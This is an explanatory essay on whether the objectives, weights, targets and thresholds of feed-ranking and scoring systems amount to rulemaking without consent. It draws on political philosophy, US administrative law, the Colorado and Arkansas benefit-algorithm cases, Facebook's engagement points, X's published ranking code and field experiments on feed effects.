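# When recommender and scoring systems amount to private rulemaking without consent

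## How company settings decide what people see and get

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, products or people that a user sees. Social networks, video services and online shops rely on these systems. A scoring system is software that gives each person a number, such as a credit score or a health-risk score. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and employers use these scores to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, extra care or an interview.

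Someone has to choose what recommender and scoring systems aim for and where to set their cutoffs. Each such choice in a working system is a setting. The people affected seldom know the settings and almost never choose them, so companies are accused of privately making rules for large numbers of people who did not consent. Judging that accusation takes a little knowledge of how the software works and how philosophers assess whether power is justified.

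### How a feed ranks posts

Most large social media feeds work in three stages, according to a paper on feed design from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The system selects posts from a very large pool, scores each one, and then orders the feed mostly by score, with adjustments for variety and room for advertisements. The company's priorities affect the feed most directly through the scores.

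Platforms ultimately want users to keep coming back and see advertisements. A single post reveals little about whether they will, but platforms can record whether a user clicked, liked, commented or kept watching. They therefore rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes as a proxy for those larger goals. Different kinds of predicted engagement can favor different posts. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) describes a user who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To rank the two, the system has to combine these predictions into a single number.

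The usual way to get one is to multiply the predicted probability of each action by a weight, which is a number saying how much that action counts, and add up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight on likes) + (chance of a comment × weight on comments) + …

Take two invented posts and one user.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, both weights at 1 | Score, comments at 15 |
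|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

With both weights at 1, post A comes first, but raising the weight on comments to 15 puts post B first by a wide margin. The order flips once that weight passes 4, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. An employee who changes that one number reorders every pair of posts that differ in this way, for every user of the feed.

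Real systems use the same kind of formula with more terms. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds up weighted predictions for likes, comments, plays and playing time. X, formerly Twitter, describes the final score in its 2026 code release as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and Slashdot reported the company's announcement that it was publishing the weighting parameters too. Besides engagement, Meta uses surveys to predict which posts people will find worth their time, and it predicts which posts are problematic enough to deserve less reach.

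A model by Milli and colleagues suggests that no single set of weights is best for everyone. It has one user and two producers who compete for the top slot, and each producer can put effort into getting clicks or likes without making anything better. For the user, the best weights favour actions that track what the user values on reflection and that the system can predict without much noise. How easily producers can game an action makes no difference to the user, because at equilibrium both producers put in the same effort and the ranking is the same as it would be without gaming. That effort still leaves the producers worse off, so the best weights for them do depend on how hard each action is to game. Even with only three parties, whoever picks the weights has to decide whose interests come first.

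### How a score sorts people

A scoring system needs a target, which is the measurable quantity that the score predicts. It usually also needs a threshold, so that people who score above it are treated differently from people who score below it.

The target a system predicts is often a stand-in for what the company wants. An employer wants people who will do good work, but past records may only show who stayed a year or who pleased a supervisor. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty of measuring what we care about "target-construct mismatch." Two employers with the same records and software can rank the same candidates differently if one predicts who will stay and the other predicts supervisors' ratings.

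The threshold raises a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and a model predicts each applicant's chance of default. The lender has been approving everyone below 10% and now moves the threshold to 15%. It then approves 150 more people, of whom 18 default and 132 repay.

The lender's score can mark an applicant who would have repaid as a likely defaulter (a false positive) or pass one who then defaults (a false negative). Moving the threshold removes 132 false positives and adds 18 false negatives.

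The new policy raises accuracy, the share of people whom the system classifies correctly, by 11.4 percentage points, because out of 1,000 people it correctly approves 132 who were wrongly refused before and wrongly approves 18 who were correctly refused. But this measure treats refusing a good customer and making a bad loan as equally serious mistakes. If the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $10,000 on a default, the new loans bring in $132,000 and cost $180,000, so the more accurate policy loses money. If a default costs only $5,000, the same policy makes $42,000. Neither calculation includes how refusal would have affected the 132 or how an unpayable debt affects the 18.

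Accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on how bad each error is and for whom. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about prostate cancer screening. A false negative may lead to death, a false positive may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently. The paper concludes that accuracy is meaningful only when error costs are balanced, the disease stays about equally common over time, and people have collectively agreed on the trade-offs, which is a political requirement rather than a statistical one.

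Setting a threshold means weighing one kind of error against another, whether or not anyone has thought about it. If its predictions are right on average, a lender that approves applicants with up to a 10% chance of default is acting as if one default were nine times as bad as turning away one good customer (0.90 divided by 0.10). With a 15% cutoff, the ratio falls to about 5.7.

### Who fixes the settings

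Four kinds of setting have now come up, and different people in a company usually fix them.

- The objective, meaning what the model has to maximise or predict, tends to come from senior management. According to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a little more of it. Sometimes one person decides. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so as to slow the spread of politically polarising posts.
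- Employees who work on ranking choose the weights. They go by user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions of a feed to different groups of users. Milli and colleagues found few guidelines for the job.
- Whoever builds the model usually defines the target. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) call this part of the "art" of data mining, since the right target is frequently not obvious.
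- The threshold normally belongs to the organisation that acts on the score, for instance a bank's credit-risk department, though it may simply keep a cut-off that the software's vendor suggested.

Several people therefore share the decision about a person, and some of them may work at another firm. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) attribute power over that person to the end-users who decide with the help of a system, the technical specialists who design it and the firms that deploy it. A loan officer who rejects an applicant may have had no part in choosing the target or the threshold.

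### What, how and who

Lazar, a political philosopher, understands power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. The employee who sets the comment weight and the manager who moves the loan threshold both have power in this sense. Lazar asks what people use power for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it.

For the comment weight, the "what" question concerns aims, such as more conversation between friends or more advertising revenue. The "how" question concerns procedure, such as whether the company applies its standards consistently, explains them, and gives people a way to object. The "who" question is whether this company, or this employee, was entitled to decide at all. Lazar calls that entitlement "authority" and thinks the "how" and "who" questions matter most when someone governs, meaning that they settle, carry out and, if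 necessary, enforce the norms of an institution or community.

Lazar argues that good results are not enough. A power-holder with good aims but no procedural limits could act differently tomorrow, so the people subject to that power remain exposed. And if the power-holder alone decides which aims are good, those who disagree have no say over the terms they live under. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, the panel that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. In Lazar's view, the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it lacks the authority to govern because it exists by Facebook's unilateral decision.

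Lazar allows an important exception. When people act within a domain that is properly theirs to control, they have the right to decide, and they may do so however they like. Much of the dispute over company settings is about whether a feed or a loan book is such a domain.

### Legitimacy is not popularity or skill

Stone and Mittelstadt treat the "who" question as one of legitimacy, the term most political philosophers use for the moral permissibility of holding power over others. They complain that writers on automated decisions keep replacing legitimacy with something else.

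One substitute is public acceptance. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy and distinguish it from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the power is permissible. A single text can blur the two. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan ask the normative question of whether it is fair to deploy a system at all, then explain that institutions need people to believe they are broadly aligned with social values.

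What the public believes about a company matters in practice, since a company that loses public support may have to change its ways. But the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, numbers look objective, and companies keep secret how the systems work. A billion contented users would be evidence that a feed is popular, but not that its owner has the right to decide what they see.

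The other substitute is doing the job well, which means that a system is accurate, its errors fall evenly across social groups, and experts run it. These qualities are desirable, but good statistics can mislead. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. For Stone and Mittelstadt, the deeper problem is that fairness, accuracy and expertise concern how someone uses power and don't explain why that person has it.

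In one thought experiment, an excellent investor has a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky bets. The investor cares about the friend and would make better decisions about the friend's money by any reasonable standard, but still has no right to take over the friend's finances. The example suggests that good intentions and better judgment don't entitle someone to power over another person. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. The example is hard for them to accommodate, because the investor could meet those conditions and still have no right to control the friend's money.

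The example does not settle the case against companies, however, because the money in it plainly belongs to the friend, whereas a lender lends its own money and a platform runs its own software. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many firms that price insurance, set loan terms or screen applicants may already hold their power legitimately, under laws that a legitimate government made. They are concerned with new relations of power, which arise when automation brings in new decision-makers or changes what existing ones can do.

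In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) ask of social media companies, "why should the companies get to decide how you experience these apps?" For many settings, it may be enough to answer that the app is their product. That answer is not enough when a company's choice of objective, weight, target or threshold stops being an ordinary business decision and becomes a binding rule over people who never agreed to it, but it is difficult to say when that happens.

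## When a model setting counts as a rule

A rule is a general standard that someone applies to future cases and that determines how people are treated. A loan officer who turns down one applicant has made a decision about that person, but a manager who tells the software to turn down everyone with a predicted chance of default above 10% has made a rule, because the instruction also covers people who have not applied yet.

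A prediction such as "this applicant has a 12% chance of default" is not a rule, because the lender could still refuse the loan, charge more for it or ignore the number. Only the threshold determines which. Habits are harder to distinguish from rules because both can produce the same record of decisions. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them by how people react to exceptions. When most officers at a bank refuse restaurant owners, they are following a rule if a supervisor treats an approval as a mistake, and only a habit if nobody minds.

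### Rules and cases in American law

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies work, has a more technical definition. In the National Archives' text, a rule is an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" meant to carry out, interpret or set law or policy. Writing, amending or repealing such a statement is rule making. An agency's other final decisions, such as granting a licence, are "orders", and the process of reaching one is adjudication.

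The distinction between a rule and an individual decision affects what protection people get. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), traces it to two Supreme Court cases about taxes. In 1908 the court held that Denver owed a hearing to property owners it had taxed based on their individual circumstances. In 1915 the court refused a hearing to people who objected to an across-the-board tax, reasoning that so many people could not each have a direct voice. Congress later created procedures for public comment on proposed rules, which came to substitute for individual hearings.

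Changing an input to a formula can be enough to require public comment. In 2014 the US health department posted a spreadsheet on a website to announce that it would count an additional group of patients when calculating certain Medicare payments to hospitals for 2012, according to SCOTUSblog. The hospitals sued. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the department had changed a "substantive legal standard" and should have taken comments first, according to Justia's summary. The ruling rests on the Medicare Act, where "substantive" has a different meaning than in the Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not show that every change to a government formula needs public comment.

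### Code as law

In the 1990s, two legal scholars argued that software regulates people much as law does. Joel Reidenberg, in *Lex Informatica* (1998), argued that the designers of networks and software set rules about information through their technical choices, and that technology can enforce those rules automatically. Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", which online means code. Code can make a forbidden act impossible, rather than threatening to punish people afterwards as a legal ban does.

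Citron gives an example from Florida, where people seeking public assistance could only apply online and had to pick their status from a menu. In 2005 the menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled those relatives to apply, but they couldn't, and caseworkers had no way to help them. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* uses the term "invisible policymaking" for design choices like this one, which determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice that US administrative law requires.

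Lessig's slogan "code is law" is too broad to settle whether a particular setting is a rule. A brick wall across a road controls where people drive, but it isn't a rule, because nobody measures drivers against a standard. A ranking formula is closer to a rule. It usually blocks nothing, and a determined user can often find a low-ranked post, but it scores every post by the same standard and distributes attention accordingly.

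### Citron's argument

Citron writes about government software, often built by private vendors, that decides such things as who gets public benefits. Citron argues that a policy often changes when programmers translate it from English into code, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, programmers seldom know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are the easiest to code. For instance, federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

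Citron then argues that the altered policy is a new rule, since it is general and the software will apply it to every future claim. Citron adds that an agency can make a rule without meaning to, because courts look at what agencies do, and cites a decision in which the court found that an agency had in fact adopted a rule after following a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because that agency had written its policy down and then kept to it, whereas a miscoded policy may be one that no official has ever read.

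The same software also decides individual claims, so it both makes rules and judges cases, without the safeguards of either process. The public cannot comment on a rule in a vendor's closed code. Claimants can ask for a hearing, but some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a result, and hearing officers tend to trust computers. An expert could examine the code, but courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and hiring an expert looks too expensive when only one person's food stamps are at stake. Citron thinks this calculation is wrong because once an expert has found a fault and a programmer has fixed it, every later claimant benefits at almost no cost.

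Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. The system classifies her as not homeless, which can reduce her food stamps. She can't tell whether the caseworker misunderstood her stay with her sister or a programmer wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. She would need a hearing to correct the first error, and the public should have had a chance to comment on the second.

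### Colorado's 900 rules

Colorado launched the system in that example, its Benefits Management System, in September 2004 after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. Citron reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against state law. Some mistakes gave benefits to people who were not eligible, such as food stamps to college students who did not work the hours that federal law required.

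The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of about 5.5%. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around the faults, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes these as over 900 rules that never went through notice and comment. Officials probably didn't ask for comments because they didn't think they were making rules.

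### Arkansas and the missing notice

For years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services deliberately changed the method. It merged two care programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began setting hours with an algorithm known as Resource Utilization Groups. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to a set of questions, and each group had a fixed allotment of hours.

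Before the algorithm, the maximum was 48 hours of home care a week in the programme for older people and 56 in the programme for younger people, according to Legal Aid figures in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Under the algorithm, most people got fewer than 40. Calo and Citron mention an amputee who lost hours because the system recorded no "foot problems".

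A federal court heard the first challenge, from a patient named Ethel Jacobs. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (Justia, 2016), the court ruled for the state on the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, and for Jacobs on her claims about notice.

In January 2017 seven other people sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017), the harms they described included going without food and lying in soiled clothing. They argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without specifically mentioning it in the published notice of the new programme. The department answered that it had substantially complied with the law and that the beneficiaries knew about the change anyway.

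The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours under the new system, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that preliminary order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court held that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, were likely to win on the merits, and did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals first. Griffen issued the final ruling on May 14, 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, he found that the notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the change, and barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

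The department got an emergency rule approved that week, without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The department also took public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. In April 2019, the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5-2 because it considered the emergency rule a proper way to comply, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

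The algorithm therefore came back into use until the department replaced it with a different assessment method in January 2019. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the state case, says in KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* that more than 2,000 of the programme's 8,000 to 9,000 members lost their benefits within a few months, although the eligibility criteria had not changed. If so, who qualified depended as much on the assessment tool as on the written criteria.

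According to Midpage's account of the arguments, the two sides disagreed about how much the department had to tell the public about a scoring method. The department did not claim that the method was too technical to count as a rule.

### What carries over to a company

Both cases concern state agencies, and much of the law in them applies only to government. The Administrative Procedure Act defines an agency as an authority of the US government, and Griffen applied an Arkansas statute about state agencies. The constitutional right to due process also binds governments. A company that changes a weight in its own feed therefore breaks none of these laws.

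Citron's complaint about distorted policy doesn't apply well to platforms either. Colorado's programmers departed from existing rules, so a lawyer could compare the code with the statute and show where it was wrong. The weight a platform gives to comments doesn't translate any public policy, so nobody can accuse the employee who set it of misreading the law. But because the rule exists only in the code, users have no official text to appeal to.

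The rest of the argument depends less on government. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) describes decision systems in which some people set the goals, others develop the criteria and others apply them to cases. It compares developing the criteria to rulemaking. Banks divide the work this way too. Like the woman in Colorado, a borrower who is refused a loan may be unable to tell whether the mistake is in her file or in the model.

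Rules are easy to make. A hotel makes one when it sets checkout at eleven, and a shop makes one when it limits returns to thirty days, but few people would call either a government. Showing that a model setting is a rule is therefore the first and easiest part of the case against companies. It leaves open whether the rule binds people who don't want to follow it and whether the company was entitled to make it.

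### Can a secret weight be a rule?

Even that first part is open to the objection that rules are supposed to guide people, as a speed limit guides drivers. Hart thought that a social rule exists only where at least some people use it as a standard for their own and others' conduct. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and counted failing to publish them among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Users cannot conform to a comment weight they have never heard of, so on this view a secret weight is a mechanism that acts on them rather than a rule.

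In Hart's account, a rule does not have to guide everyone it affects. Officials must accept the rules that identify what counts as law, but ordinary citizens need only obey. Similarly, a secret lending threshold can guide loan officers without guiding applicants. The weight a feed gives to comments can also be a rule, even though no employee consults it each time the feed loads. If the chosen weight were 15 and the software started using 5, engineers would treat this as a fault and fix it, whereas a departure from a mere habit would not call for correction.

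Judges have also dealt with rules that the people affected could not see. Citron cites a 1988 appeals court decision that found computer-generated benefit notices deficient because they did not tell claimants they had violated a rule of thumb. That objection makes sense only if officials were already applying the rule. Bell (2021) lists judging people by "announced criteria" among the principles of administrative law, and officials can breach that principle only by using criteria they have not announced.

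People try to work out hidden standards and follow them. Some TikTok creators say "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the app demotes videos that use the plainer word. Job applicants copy phrases from the advertisement into their CVs in case software screens for them, and borrowers pay down their credit cards before they apply for a mortgage. Institutions keep standards secret partly because they expect this kind of response. Citron notes that the US government won't tell travellers whether they are on its "No Fly" list, so that people on the list cannot get round it.

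Guessing at a rule is a poor substitute for reading a published one, however. A creator who avoids a word that the app never penalised is following a rule that doesn't exist. Other people cannot respond at all. For example, a patient whose risk score depends on last year's medical bills can't change those bills. Fuller's point seems to be more about how well a company makes its rules than whether it makes any.

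asure how well a company makes its rules, more than whether it makes any.

### Hard cases

Bugs are the first difficulty in deciding when a setting counts as a rule. Citron counts a miscoded policy as a rule from the day the software starts applying it, whatever the programmer intended. Under Hart's test it isn't a rule, since programmers who notice a bug treat it as a mistake and not as their standard. Under either view, it is a rule once the people in charge know about the bug and leave it running. In May 2005, a newspaper reported that Colorado's system was causing trouble for cancer patients, but the problem wasn't corrected until March 2007. For most of that time, the state was applying a rule it had ample opportunity to know about.

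Nobody at a company chooses most of what a model learns. Suppose a lender's model detects that people who apply after midnight default more often. Bell counts such nonintuitive correlations among the features of artificial intelligence that threaten the values of administrative law. By itself, the pattern only supports a prediction. It becomes part of a rule when the lender decides to refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, much as a law can tie pensions to a price index that no legislator calculates. The lender chose the target, set the threshold and decided to use the model. If retraining removes the midnight pattern, the lender's rule is still to refuse anyone above 10%, but different people will be refused.

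A two-week A/B test is still a rule while it runs. The federal definition requires future effect but sets no minimum duration, and Arkansas's highest court accepted the state's emergency rule, which was a stopgap. A platform that gives comments a weight of 15 for half its users is applying a general standard to that half. A slightly different feed usually has little effect over two weeks, but a stricter loan threshold could cause someone to lose a house in that time.

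If the software uses the same method to work out every user's weights from their past behaviour, that method is the rule, even though the different weights look like millions of separate decisions. Income tax works the same way, with one schedule producing different bills.

An employee who manually exempts one account from a spam filter has made a decision about that account. In the ordinary sense, the exemption is a rule only if the employee is following a general policy, such as exempting every account with over a million followers. American law might still call a similar act by an agency a rule, because the federal definition includes statements of "particular applicability" and expressly covers the approval of future rates and prices. An employee who exempts accounts on a whim is not making rules, and other users may have more reason to object to that than to the filter.

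## What changing a feed's objective does: Facebook and X

A government that changes a tax expects people to change their behavior, and some usually do so in ways it didn't want. If a feed's objective works like public policy, changing it should have similar consequences. Most of the evidence comes from Facebook, whose internal documents leaked in 2021, and from X, which has published much of its ranking code and where researchers have run several experiments.

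### Facebook's points system

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. That December, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly drew up a plan to rank its News Feed by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. Product managers, who had been trying to help people find relevant content, would now try to get them to interact with friends and family.

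Zuckerberg said the change would be good for users because research suggested that passively watching videos did less for their well-being than interacting with other people. He expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, describes another motive that the company publicised less. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook if the decline continued.

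Facebook measured success with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. One substantial comment could count as much as thirty likes, and the scale did not distinguish angry comments from friendly ones.

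Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful and used the answers to adjust its weights, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. That finding supports the multipliers better than it supports a thirtyfold gap between a like and a comment.

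*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept users engaged. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Engagement did not suffer, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, so the extra weight on anger had apparently done little to keep users engaged.

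### How publishers and parties responded

By Facebook's own measures, the 2018 change mostly worked. Tests that August suggested that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users were less happy, and many told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

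Online publishers lost readers in the first half of 2018. Traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums, according to figures from the measurement firm Comscore cited by Hagey and Horwitz.

Some publishers and politicians also changed what they made. In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care struggled to find readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

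One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

Most of these people had a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. Some of the evidence also fits other explanations. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in fifteen months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, noticed political videos doing worse in mid-2017, before the new metric existed.

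Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence. One part of its formula favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. When the company's data scientists reduced its effect for civic and health posts, less false material spread. Facebook adopted the change in spring 2020, and the team proposed extending it to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

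The episode looks much like policymaking. Executives set a goal and chose a way to pursue it, people outside the company adapted, and staff reported the side effects to someone who could act on them. But Zuckerberg judged fixes by whether they reduced the metric that was causing the problems, and the publishers and parties could do little except complain.

### What X has published

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In March 2023 the company published part of its ranking code, which Musk said would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the ranking weights from that period as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. At those weights, raising the predicted chance of a reply by one percentage point helped a post as much as raising the predicted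 chance of a like by 27 points.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the 2023 code explicitly favoured paying users. It multiplied the scores of authors with the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy with a subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. But CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that the code release lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data.

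X's September 2025 update to its published code revealed less about what the company rewarded. The update contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default, because X keeps the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer traced the code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where it depends on something X left out. For example, X's language model, Grok, can label a post as spam or low quality, but the release doesn't define either label. The explicit boosts for paying users no longer run, but the ranking model still uses an author's checkmark, and outsiders cannot tell how much it matters.

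X published a rewritten system in January 2026, and Musk promised new releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July he said X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite outsiders to check that it matched the running system. The August release included actual weights, and Li and Gao note that the weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5. X also began letting frequent posters download a file showing whether it had labelled their account or posts. Its head of product said engineers would consider code that outsiders submitted, according to Slashdot.

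Mick, a user who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X has raised the published penalty weight for a predicted "not interested" click four times since August, from 43.2 to 55.72. By Mick's reading, X has also written code that stops counting predicted replies when Grok classifies a post as bait for them, though the final setting that turns this on is not public.

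Publishing a weight reveals only part of how a feed works, because the weight multiplies predictions from a model trained on past behaviour. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that biases once visible in the source code are now in that model. Readers of the code also cannot confirm that X is running it, which is why the outside check Musk promised matters.

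### What people see

Ranking greatly changes what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred Twitter users in 2023 about posts from their own engagement-ranked feeds and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely posts typically differ) overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

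Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking risked reinforcing echo chambers. Even if a platform asks users what they want, someone still has to decide whether a calmer feed is worth seeing fewer posts from the other political side.

A feed's political lean also varies with how it is ranked. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Twitter's own researchers found, before Musk bought the company, that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in a 2023 experiment that X's algorithmic feed showed users more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news media than its chronological feed did.

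Adjusting the weights may not be enough to change these patterns. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated the spread of posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure that low-credibility sources gained, and sometimes increased it. The formula adds up the predicted reactions, so enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought, worked better in the simulation. Facebook's experience is a reason for caution, since many of the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post were people arguing about race.

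### What people believe

The effects on beliefs are smaller and less consistent. Four large field experiments test them most directly. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up in people's X feeds. Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithmic feed on for some users and off for others. Around the 2024 election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*).

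| Experiment | Users and length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram, three months | Chronological feed | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, ten days | Hostile political posts moved down or up | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, about seven weeks | Algorithmic feed switched on or off | Switching on moved some policy views to the right; switching off had little effect |
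| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap in feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100 |

On X, users whom researchers moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable, according to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. But switching feeds in either direction did not change which party users identified with or how warmly they felt about each party.

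This result may be compatible with the 2020 trial, although the two seem to conflict. Guess and colleagues only took people off a ranked feed, and doing the same on X also had little effect. Users who tried X's algorithm started following conservative activists and kept following them after switching back, so the earlier ranking still affected their chronological feed. Most people in the Meta trial had already used ranked feeds for years, so any lasting influence might have occurred before the trial began.

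The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. In the 2020 trial, the chronological feed showed Facebook users less uncivil content but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, so opposing effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect. The platforms and years also differed, so a result from X in 2023 may be weak evidence about Facebook in 2020.

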